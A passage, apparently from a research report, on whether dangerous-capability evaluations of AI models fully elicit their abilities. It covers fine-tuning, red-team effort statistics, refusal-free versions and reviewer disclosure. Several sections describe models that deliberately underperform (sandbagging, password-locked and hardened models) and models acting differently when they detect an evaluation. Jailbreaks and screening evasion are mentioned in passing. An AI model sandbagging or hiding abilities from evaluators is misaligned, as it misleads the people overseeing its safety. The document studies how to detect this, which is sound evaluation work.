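The Network also advises evaluators to divide their tasks into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, a larger set for tuning their settings, and the remainder for the final result only. It considers tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. In most research, the main concern is a final score that is too high. This is less worrying in an inability argument, where a higher score makes the model look more dangerous. The greater risk there is that testers will choose settings that suit the development tasks but work badly on the final ones, making the final score too low. METR (2024)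 therefore treats a development score far above the test score as a warning sign, and suggests also testing a version of the agent that is less closely fitted to the development tasks.

Testers should set a stopping rule in advance. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, they should keep working until they have fixed every known spurious failure and dealt with all the major types of genuine failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. This rule is easier to check than a general appeal to diminishing returns, because a reviewer can read the failed runs and identify the type of each failure.

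UK AISI describes another way to choose a budget, proposed by Irregular, in which testers look for the budget with the lowest cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes). This figure is high for small budgets because few attempts succeed, and it rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that fail anyway. But an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to spend much more than the budget this method selects. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks, which is closer to the evidence needed to argue that a model lacks a capability.

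The report should also explain how the testers looked for spurious failures. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the scoring software rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR found the problem by reading transcripts from tasks where Claude Code or Codex did unusually badly, and then rescored the runs. The Network warns that a faulty or compressed version of the model can also lower scores, and recommends comparing early results with the developer's published ones.

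METR described its 2024 guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Its current practice is similar. It chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, runs each task in a larger test set six times, and then checks for cheating and for budgets that were too small. The 2024 guidelines also ask testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so. A capable team's failure is better evidence than the declaration.

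### What a flat curve leaves open

Suppose testers run the model in the vulnerability example five times on each of 20 development programs, with up to 16 million tokens per run. They record when each of the 100 runs first succeeds and when the model stops trying:

| Tokens per run | Successful runs so far | Runs still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 80 |
| 2 million | 17 | 55 |
| 4 million | 21 | 30 |
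| 8 million | 22 | 6 |
| 16 million | 22 | 0 |

The number of successes levels off at 22. McFadyen and colleagues offer a numerical test for this. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and scale it to a tenfold increase:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here *y* is the score in percentage points and *cap* is the largest budget. They describe the remaining growth as weak if *g* is below 1. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, the last doubling of the budget must add less than about 0.3 points to meet this test. The example fails at 8 million tokens because the last doubling added one success in 100 runs, which makes *g* about 3.3. It passes at 16 million, where *g* is zero.

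But only six runs were still in progress after 8 million tokens, so the last doubling of the token budget tested very little. Even if 40% of such runs would eventually succeed, there would be about a 5% chance (0.6^6) that all six failed. The other 72 unsuccessful runs had already ended because the model gave up or submitted a wrong answer. That is the main reason the curve is flat, and prompting the model to check its answer and try a different approach might have kept it going.

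McFadyen and colleagues did give their models a prompt of this kind. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsolved runs ended because the model had begun repeating itself, before it ran out of tokens. Repetition is better evidence of a limit than stopping early. The researchers still caution that a different scaffold, or a different way of dividing the budget, might reveal more ability. For example, splitting the same total budget between ten separate attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%.

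A time limit, a scaffold that loses track of earlier steps, or a gap in difficulty between tasks can also flatten a curve. If 16 million tokens are enough for all the easy programs and the remaining ones need 100 million, the score will stay level between those two budgets and then rise again. A sandbagging model could produce a flat curve at any level below its true ability.

The developer in the example can therefore report that the last doubling of the budget added no successes with this prompt, scaffold and set of tools. This is a measured claim in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense. To reach the useful claim that a novice could not get much more out of the model, the developer also has to show why the runs ended and that the obvious changes to the prompt, scaffold and tools do not lead to more successes.

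## What fine-tuning can show about abilities that prompting misses

Testers can report only on the prompts, tools and budgets they tried, however long they search. Fine-tuning lets them look for an ability without first finding the prompt that triggers it. They train the model, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its output), and then run the test again. Safety researchers widely regard the result as the strongest evidence about elicitation, but it is harder to interpret than it looks because training can also teach the model something new.

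### Why a small amount of training is informative

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and the capability is hidden from testers who don't know such a prompt. A prompt that supplies the skill itself doesn't count, so a model that can translate French words only with a French–English dictionary in its prompt doesn't possess that skill.

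Suppose the model in the vulnerability example finds three flaws, then finds 22 after training on ten worked solutions to other programs. Ten solutions are far too few to teach a model to analyse software, so it almost certainly had most of the skill already. If the testers instead train it on 5,000 good solutions and it still finds only four flaws, its low score is probably not just the result of a poor prompt.

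The Kemeny and Oppenheim measure of evidence shows the difference, again with invented figures. With prompting alone, a model that can find 20 flaws might still score below 20 in 60 tests out of 100, and a model that can't might do so in 95. After fine-tuning, the first figure might fall to 10, and the second to 90 because training would occasionally teach the weaker model enough to pass. As evidence that a model can't find 20 flaws, a score below 20 then measures 0.23 with prompting alone and 0.80 after fine-tuning.

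### Recovering abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Testers rarely know everything a real model can do, so they can't tell whether an elicitation method has found all its abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured the models' true ability with the password, then tried to reach that level without it.

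Fine-tuning usually recovered hidden performance. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

Fine-tuning worked less well with poor demonstrations. Locked models trained on examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than that model but often stayed far below their own hidden level of ability, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and argue that this weakens the conclusions. The locked models also fell well short at explaining errors in code, even with good demonstrations, probably because they couldn't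 imitate the examples well.

Testers who have no demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This training recovered most of the hidden coding ability, but it depended on the model sometimes succeeding by chance. On mathematics problems, a locked model imitating a very weak one produced too few correct solutions for the training to reinforce.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues added a harder test, in which a second round of training protected the hidden ability against elicitation. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, built models with and without this protection. On eleven models with only an ordinary password lock, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the performance gap. (Above 100%, a model did better than it had with the password.)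 On the protected models, it recovered at most 19%, although the password still restored nearly all of the original performance. A developer who relied on that fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the ability.

The hardened result comes from four training runs, and more fine-tuning might have recovered more. It still suggests that the high recovery rates depend partly on how easy the locks were to open. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also makes the point that if almost any method can elicit the hidden ability, success is evidence of a weak lock rather than a strong method.

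Le and colleagues also tested an alternative to fine-tuning that edits a few of the model's internal signals to match those it produces when answering honestly. It recovered 94% to 101% on the ordinary locks without changing any weights, but failed on the hardened type. The method needs some examples of honest behaviour, which testers may not have for a model that is really sandbagging.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could find sandbagging models under time pressure. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to identify them. After up to 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and measurements of internal activity, the blue team had classified one model correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly.

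Fine-tuning worked better than the blue team's score suggests. Training on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The blue team still missed one of them, Oak, which underperformed on a single hacking test. The team had no time to set up training for tasks that involve tools, and training Oak on other tasks left its hacking score unchanged. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the same kind of task as the test. A developer who fine-tunes only on convenient tasks could miss a model like Oak.

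### Telling a hidden skill from a new one

Oak's results also show that gains are hard to interpret. One demonstration raised its hacking score by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13. The rest of the gain must have come from something other than removing the lock, such as correcting ordinary under-elicitation or new learning. In a tic-tac-toe test, the opponent always played the same way, so models could win nearly every game by copying the moves in the demonstration. A model that wasn't sandbagging also gained ten points on difficult science questions.

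According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), the usual measurements don't cleanly distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching it. A model with a hidden skill and a model without it can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data. Knowing the training method isn't enough to tell the two apart either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen what it could already do.

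The amount of data needed to bring out an ability by fine-tuning is a useful clue to whether the model already had it. Developers sometimes train models to resist harmful fine-tuning, but this training tends to suppress an ability without removing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research in which fewer than 100 examples undid such protections. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model never learns the ability. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that undoing filtering often takes much more computing power. In one experiment summarised in *The Open-Weight Problem*, language models trained on filtered data still did poorly on questions about biological risks after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant documents.

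Filtering a skill out of the training data doesn't always mean the model lacked it before fine-tuning, because the model can learn part of the skill from related material that the filter let through. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes how researchers used common techniques to recover harmful knowledge from biological models despite such filtering. If a model shows an ability after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, it may already have had part of that ability.

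In the vulnerability example, the testers could also train the model on one type of flaw and test it on another. Improvement on both would suggest that training had unlocked a general skill, because the examples covered only the first type. Greenblatt and colleagues found transfer of this kind, sometimes even between areas locked with different passwords. But a lack of transfer doesn't prove that the skill was new. Oak's hidden hacking ability appeared only after training on the hacking test itself, so a tester who relied on transfer would have mistaken it for new learning.

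Whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or adds it matters mainly when attackers can't train the model themselves. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so an added skill is as relevant as a revealed one. If attackers can only send prompts to a closed model, a skill added by fine-tuning makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A low score after training supports the inability argument in both cases. After a high score, the developer of a closed model can either treat the model as having the ability or show that attackers couldn't bring it out without training.

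### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used fine-tuning as safety evidence in 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

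The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train it to search the web and answer questions from several specialist datasets. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits a flaw to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

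The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. During fine-tuning, gpt-oss improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

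Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several possible next steps, and neither added more than four percentage points.

These results are better evidence about OpenAI's training than about the model's limits. The fine-tuned model often failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools or abandoned promising approaches, and a different training method might correct some of these faults. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on models trained for cybersecurity, reports that performance on capture-the-flag challenges depends heavily on how developers post-train a model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited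 and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that more elaborate scaffolds might have helped.

They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, even though OpenAI had fine-tuned only gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore probably underestimated what attackers could do with the other models. This strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little to existing risks, but not the claim that gpt-oss itself cannot cause harm. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add little and together reach a dangerous level.

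### What outside reviewers asked OpenAI to change

OpenAI showed its plans to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) published its own account of the review. It had made 17 of the recommendations and classed six as highly urgent:

| METR's urgent request | OpenAI's response |
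|---|---|
| Check the results on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and reran all the models |
| Train the model on data more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures into which o3 had deliberately inserted errors |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computing power at test time | Published these results for one evaluation |
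| State the attacker's assumed computing power, expertise and data | Added a description of the attacker |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for "High" capability and justify using ProtocolQA | Explained the use of ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

ProtocolQA mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests. If poor training data had held down the ProtocolQA score, OpenAI might have lost its main reason for placing the model below "High". METR addressed this weakness by asking for more relevant training data, which shows how a reviewer can improve fine-tuning evidence without running the training.

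The missing criteria are a more serious problem. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. A reviewer could therefore judge whether the elicitation was thorough, but not how far the result was from the level OpenAI considered dangerous.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations from the wider group. One was to apply a stronger scaffold to all the evaluations, which OpenAI expected to add little.

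Experts have since recommended similar tests for other open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes testing models by deliberately retraining them for harm among its priorities. A related AISI study of open-weight protein models in October 2026 found that filtering the original training data was an effective and selective safeguard, but one that might not survive fine-tuning. AISI was testing a safeguard and OpenAI was deciding whether to release a general-purpose model, but in both cases testing only the original model would have missed what others could turn it into through fine-tuning.

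### Limits of fine-tuning evidence

Good demonstrations are hardest to obtain for the abilities that matter most. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples. For open-ended work such as research, testers may be unable to write a good example answer at all. Taylor and colleagues add that examples from another model can disrupt how a reasoning model works through problems, which could lower its score. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but testers must still be able to recognise a good answer.

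An attacker may also have better data than the testers, which Goemans and colleagues list as defeater D8.2. OpenAI had specialist biology datasets that few novices could assemble, so its study probably covered what novices could do, but not necessarily what states could do.

Cost limits how often developers can repeat such tests. Training on one demonstration is cheap, but matching the attacker in the gpt-oss study could cost millions of dollars. Each new model or type of threat would need another round. A developer could reserve the most expensive training for models close to a capability threshold and run a cheaper version on the rest.

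Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a model because they don't have its weights. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the OpenAI model, including one without biological safeguards. Testing such a version can show whether refusals were lowering a score, but it can't replace training the model on the task. The gpt-oss review suggests a compromise in which the developer runs the training and outsiders help choose the data and read the transcripts. Outsiders would still depend on the developer to train the model properly.

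### Which subclaims fine-tuning can support

Fine-tuning best supports the claim that the testers didn't miss a prompt that would have revealed the ability. To support this claim, the testers have to train the model on good examples of the same kind of task as the final test, and the model must still score low on programs it didn't see in training. For an open-weight model, fine-tuning can also support the claim that an attacker with similar data and computing power couldn't train the model to reach the threshold.

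Fine-tuning gives weaker support to C8.2, the claim that the model isn't underperforming strategically or because of its training. In experiments by Le and colleagues, fine-tuning restored at least 90% of a hidden ability on all eleven ordinary locks, which meets the sample pass condition for C8.2, but it fell far short on the hardened type. A developer who reports passing this test should therefore also report how difficult the lock was to open. Even success on a difficult lock wouldn't show that fine-tuning works on a model that is deliberately resisting it.

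Fine-tuning alone provides little evidence about tools and scaffolds, which can have large effects on scores. Greenblatt and colleagues say their method can't measure these gains, or skills that a very large training run might add. The developer has to test the tools and scaffolds separately, ideally on both the fine-tuned model and the original. Unless it has other evidence, it also has to assume that its training examples were good enough and that no relevant attacker has much better ones.

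## What red-teaming effort and evaluator expertise can show

Where fine-tuning isn't practical, developers and outside evaluators often rely on simpler evidence about who tried to elicit a dangerous ability from the model and how hard they tried. For example, a developer might report that a red team of ten experts spent 200 hours on a model without success. The strength of this evidence for an inability argument depends on what the experts did in that time.

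### Effort and coverage

"Effort" can mean the hours experts worked, the attempts they made, the money they spent on computing, or the access they had to the model. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts published exercises by the testers' expertise, the length of the exercise, the number of people, and whether they worked alone or in teams. An exercise can rate high on one measure and low on another. A thousand volunteers who spend ten minutes each put in about as many hours as one specialist who works for a month, but no volunteer would have time to build a scaffold.

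All these figures describe what went into a test. To infer that elicitation was adequate, the developer also has to claim that the testing covered the methods relevant attackers would use, and that claim needs separate evidence. For example, Taylor and colleagues' testers worked long hours but did not use fine-tuning, and they still misjudged most of the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not necessarily mean the risks are low, especially if the team had limited access or resources. Results can also depend on the team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

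### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose the testers in the vulnerability example pick one program whose flaw the model missed. They make *n* independent attempts with the same prompt, tools and budget, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

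The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 failures the bound is 4.9%, close to 3/60, or 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this "rule of three" to tests for harmful outputs and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

At a success rate of 4.9%, an attacker would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To be 95% confident that this chance is at most 5%, testers would need about 5,800 failures. At $10 per attempt, roughly the average cost of UK AISI's 50-million-token runs, testing a single program would cost $58,000.

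The bound also applies only to the set-up that the testers sampled. If they never let the model run code, 60 failures limit only its success rate without running code, and it might still find the flaw half the time when it can. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution of prompts doesn't limit the rate under another unless some assumption links the two. In an inability argument, the linking assumption is that the testers' set-up was about as good as the attackers'. This assumption is most of what elicitation adequacy means, so the arithmetic can't establish that elicitation was adequate.

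### Counting attempts

Testers can easily overstate *n*. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each shaped by the model's last answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the prompts are not independent. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. The upper bound is 95% after one failed trial and 45% after five.

Total testing hours alone are therefore not enough to calculate an upper bound on the success rate. PureSource News reports that participants in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, spent over 1,000 hours on the safety classifiers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards on many different requests). If 50 people worked separately for 20 hours each, the upper bound on the success rate of a 20-hour campaign is about 6%. If five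 people worked separately for 200 hours each, the upper bound for a 200-hour campaign is 45%, although each campaign was longer and probably better. The bounty tested safeguards, but the same problem arises when testers look for abilities.

Similar prompts cause a milder version of the problem. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 60 attempts consist of six templates with ten variations each and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 32 independent attempts, and the bound rises from 4.9% to roughly 9%.

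A skilled campaign can still provide much stronger evidence than a single prompt. Suppose a team succeeds in 90 campaigns out of 100 when a model has the ability. It also reports success in 10 out of 100 when the model lacks it, perhaps because the expert unwittingly supplied the answer. As evidence that the model lacks the ability, one failed campaign scores 0.80 on the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure. If the team succeeds in only 20 campaigns out of 100 when the model has the ability, the same failure scores 0.06.

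To find out which kind of team it has, a developer needs to have the team try the same procedure on a positive control, a reference model that definitely has the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed with them. However, if the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, the team's success rate on the reference model will make its failure on the model under test look more informative than it is.

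### Testing a version that does not refuse

Sometimes a red team fails because the model refuses to help. Developers can distinguish refusal from inability by switching off the surrounding filters and testing a "helpful-only" or "railfree" version, without the refusals trained into the public model. An inability argument can't rely on safeguards, so its evidence should come from tests like this.

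Refusals can determine whether a model scores above or below a threshold. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model was given 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats. It scored 63%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. That means it gave 38 right answers, refused 16 questions and made six mistakes. Leaving out the refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, but finding out how many of the 16 the model knew would require testing a version that answers all 60 questions.

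SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a starker case, in which the task was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The version OpenAI planned to release refused outright, while the railfree version did better than any other model SecureBio had tested, although its method would be inconvenient in practice. METR also received a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation.

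Helpful-only versions don't always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the standard version 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher figure. Removing refusals also doesn't fix a weak scaffold or stop a model from sandbagging.

### What developers disclose about testers

Public accounts of who tested a model vary widely in detail. The Future of Life Institute (2025) checked seven companies for human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and listed only one, at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of two later exercises, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has a short paragraph on outside testing. The table compares these with SecureBio's work. A dash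 means the account gives no figure.

| Test | Testers | Time | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bioweapons acquisition trial | Groups of 8 to 10, hired through two contractors | Up to two days | Safeguards removed |
| Anthropic's exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2 | 16 participants in each scenario | 16 hours | Looser biology and cyber safeguards than the Fable version |
| SecureBio's manual assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol | Staff with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics | – | Railfree, filters off |
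| Outside testing of Grok 4.20 | Unnamed third parties | – | Early version |

Even the exercises described more fully involved few people. In the Mythos 5.2 exercises, no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. If all 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario had worked alone, 16 failures would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 17% among similar people. They worked in teams, so there were fewer independent trials. With four teams of four, the bound would be 53%. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's judgement that the model is below the next biological threshold, but asks what score would have put it above. Without an answer, a reviewer can't tell what would have counted as a success.

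The numbers were even smaller for an earlier model. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons, and disclosed no outside check of its conclusion. The review still agrees with the conclusion. Experts can also disagree about what they saw, so replacing one of three could change the majority view. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes a split over whether that model had reached the level of a "knowledgeable specialist", though none of the experts thought it a world-leading expert.

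### What kind of expertise helps

Testers need to know both the subject and how to get good work out of a model. A virologist can spot a flawed protocol but may never have set up an agent. In the Mythos 5.2 exercises, a team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report, so subject knowledge probably helped. But the teams had significant operational trouble, some of which may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model, so under-elicitation could explain part of the low feasibility scores. SecureBio's arrangement partly addresses this, because OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of GPT-5.6 Sol while SecureBio's scientists kept control of the method.

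If an expert guides the model to a flaw, the result may reflect the expert's skill, so it doesn't show that a novice could do the same. A failure despite expert guidance is good evidence for an inability argument, since a novice would probably fail too. To separate the model's contribution from the expert's, testers can add a control group that works without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for safety research to focus on the difference between what people can do with a model and what they can do with conventional tools.

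Independence also matters because a developer's employees, who may know the model best, work for a company that benefits from a low score. An outside firm that hopes to be hired again has a weaker version of the same incentive. METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, which removed that incentive but also meant that nobody at the companies could supply internal tools or explain odd results. A reviewer should therefore ask about independence and access separately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company only 10% for outside open-ended red-teaming. The company's policy described a "strong network" of testers with deep expertise but, among other gaps, didn't detail their methods.

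### When another team gets further

A reviewer's view of GPT-6 Astra can depend heavily on which test they read. The security company Irregular ran the model in closed environments without internet access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, but none of the seven in the hardest category, "Elite". Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But even if the seven Elite challenges were a random sample of such problems, failing all of them would be compatible with the model solving up to 35% of such problems.

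OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of a task. The experts could supervise but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, though the test build lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

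The two teams attacked different targets, so their results can't show how much of the gap came from web access, subagents, time or the targets. But a developer with only Irregular's result could have argued that Astra was unable to attack hardened systems, which OpenAI's result refutes. A one-day limit would also have ended testing before the browser attack first worked, at 29 hours.

Adding people to an evaluation doesn't always elicit more from a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. A red team of novices could therefore have underestimated the models' ability, and an automated test would have come closer to it.

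### Whether evaluators need an advantage over users

Before release, a small group tests a model for a few weeks. After release, far more people can use it for months and share whatever works. Testers who only match one user's effort will probably miss methods that users collectively find, so some critics argue that testers need an advantage.

By the calculation above, testers need about 58 failed attempts for every attempt an attacker can make, or 5.8 million for 1,000 attackers with 100 attempts each. Testers with better access need fewer. Suppose that, in trials on a reference model, testers with a helpful-only version and a view of the model's reasoning succeed ten times as often per attempt as novices. About 580 failures by these testers would then give the same assurance as 5,800 by novices, provided the ratio also holds for the new model.

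OpenAI gave its internal red team this kind of advantage when looking for jailbreaks in Astra. The team could read the model's reasoning and the private safeguard policies, and one part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI then worked to block these jailbreaks. Four outside firms could see only the stage at which the safeguards had blocked a request, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The comparison is loose, because the jailbreaks found internally may not have met those criteria either, but it fits the view that access can matter more than the number of teams.

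Cost is the main objection. Goemans and colleagues ask testers only to match the relevant attacker, and most users will never attempt an attack. If that attacker is a novice, testing at the level of a state attacker could be expensive and overstate the risk from novices. The uplift study supports this view, because its novices often got less out of the models than plain automated runs did. Expert time is also scarce, and the review of Mythos 5.1 warns that slow tests based on expert judgement may become impractical as models improve.

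But an average novice is the wrong person to match. A single success can be enough for serious harm, and published methods spread. Testers should therefore match the most successful attackers of the relevant type, and take any further advantage that costs little, such as a version without refusals. As with fine-tuning, they can save the most expensive work for models near a threshold. (Methods that people invent after release are a separate problem, which a safety margin might cover.)

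### A minimum record of effort and expertise

A reviewer could use the record below to judge a red team's failure in the vulnerability example. It uses the trial unit and the positive control from Kaur's reporting template, with added details about the people. The entries are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker to match | A novice with $1,000 and four weeks |
| Testers | Twelve vulnerability researchers with at least three years' experience, all of whom have built scaffolds before |
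| Ties to the developer | Four are employees. Eight work for outside firms that earn the same fee whatever they find and may publish their results. |
| Access | Helpful-only version with visible reasoning and no filters, but no fine-tuning |
| Time and money | 20 hours per person and up to $1,000 of computing per program |
| Trials | Twelve separate campaigns, one per person, with no shared notes |
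| Methods | A list of the prompts, tools and scaffolds each person tried, and of known methods that nobody tried |
| Positive control | The same procedure on a reference model that can find 20 flaws succeeded in nine of ten campaigns |
| Result | No campaign found 20 of the 40 flaws, and the best found five. The logs show why each campaign ended. |

Without the positive control, the 12 failures would only show that such campaigns succeed less than 22% of the time, which could mean that either the model or the team is weak. Nine successes out of ten on the reference model put the team's true success rate with a capable model at 61% or more, with 95% confidence. At a 61% success rate, the chance of 12 failures in a row is about 1 in 70,000. Bad luck is therefore not a serious explanation, and the reviewer can concentrate on whether the new model would respond to these testers as the reference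 model did. It would not if it were sandbagging or needed a tool on the list of untried methods.

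## What each choice hides from reviewers or shows them

A detailed record of the testing is useful only to a reviewer who knows that the conclusion depends on it. The reviewer also needs to know how strong the support for adequate elicitation is, who is responsible for it, and what would overturn it. Assumptions, supported subclaims and confidence arguments differ in how easily a reviewer can find this out.

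### What a reviewer can see in each form

The table compares the forms for the vulnerability example. It includes a safety case that leaves out elicitation, as short versions of the inability argument often do.

| Treatment of elicitation | Does the conclusion depend on it? | How strong is the support? | Who answers for it? | What would overturn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | Not visible | Not visible | Nobody | Not visible |
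| Assumption | Visible beside the main argument | No support to examine | Whoever relies on the conclusion | Visible only if the wording is specific |
| Supported subclaim | Visible in the main argument | Visible to anyone who can open the evidence | The developer | Visible if the claim has pass conditions |
| Confidence argument | Visible to readers who follow the link | Visible in the separate argument | The developer, and anyone who signs it off | Visible if the argument lists its gaps |
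| Accepted residual doubt | Visible beside the step it affects | Visible as an estimate of the remaining risk | The person who accepted the doubt | Visible if the record gives a trigger for reopening it |

An assumption suits an executive with little time. They can quickly understand "the model cannot help a novice, provided that the tests brought out what it can do", but may never read as far as the third level of a supported subclaim.

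A subclaim is more useful than an assumption to a specialist who has a week and access to the run logs. If the developer claims that none of the five highest-ranked public scaffolds adds more than two flaws, the specialist can run those scaffolds and check. If the developer only assumes adequate elicitation, the specialist first has to work out what it would have required, and then ask for the records.

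This advantage shrinks for readers who can't see the evidence. If a developer publishes the diagram but keeps the logs confidential, the public sees a supported claim but still has to trust the developer's account of the logs. For these readers, the subclaim amounts to an assumption about the developer's honesty, although it looks stronger than one. METR avoided this problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by listing OpenAI's unverified assertions beside the assumptions they were relevant to.

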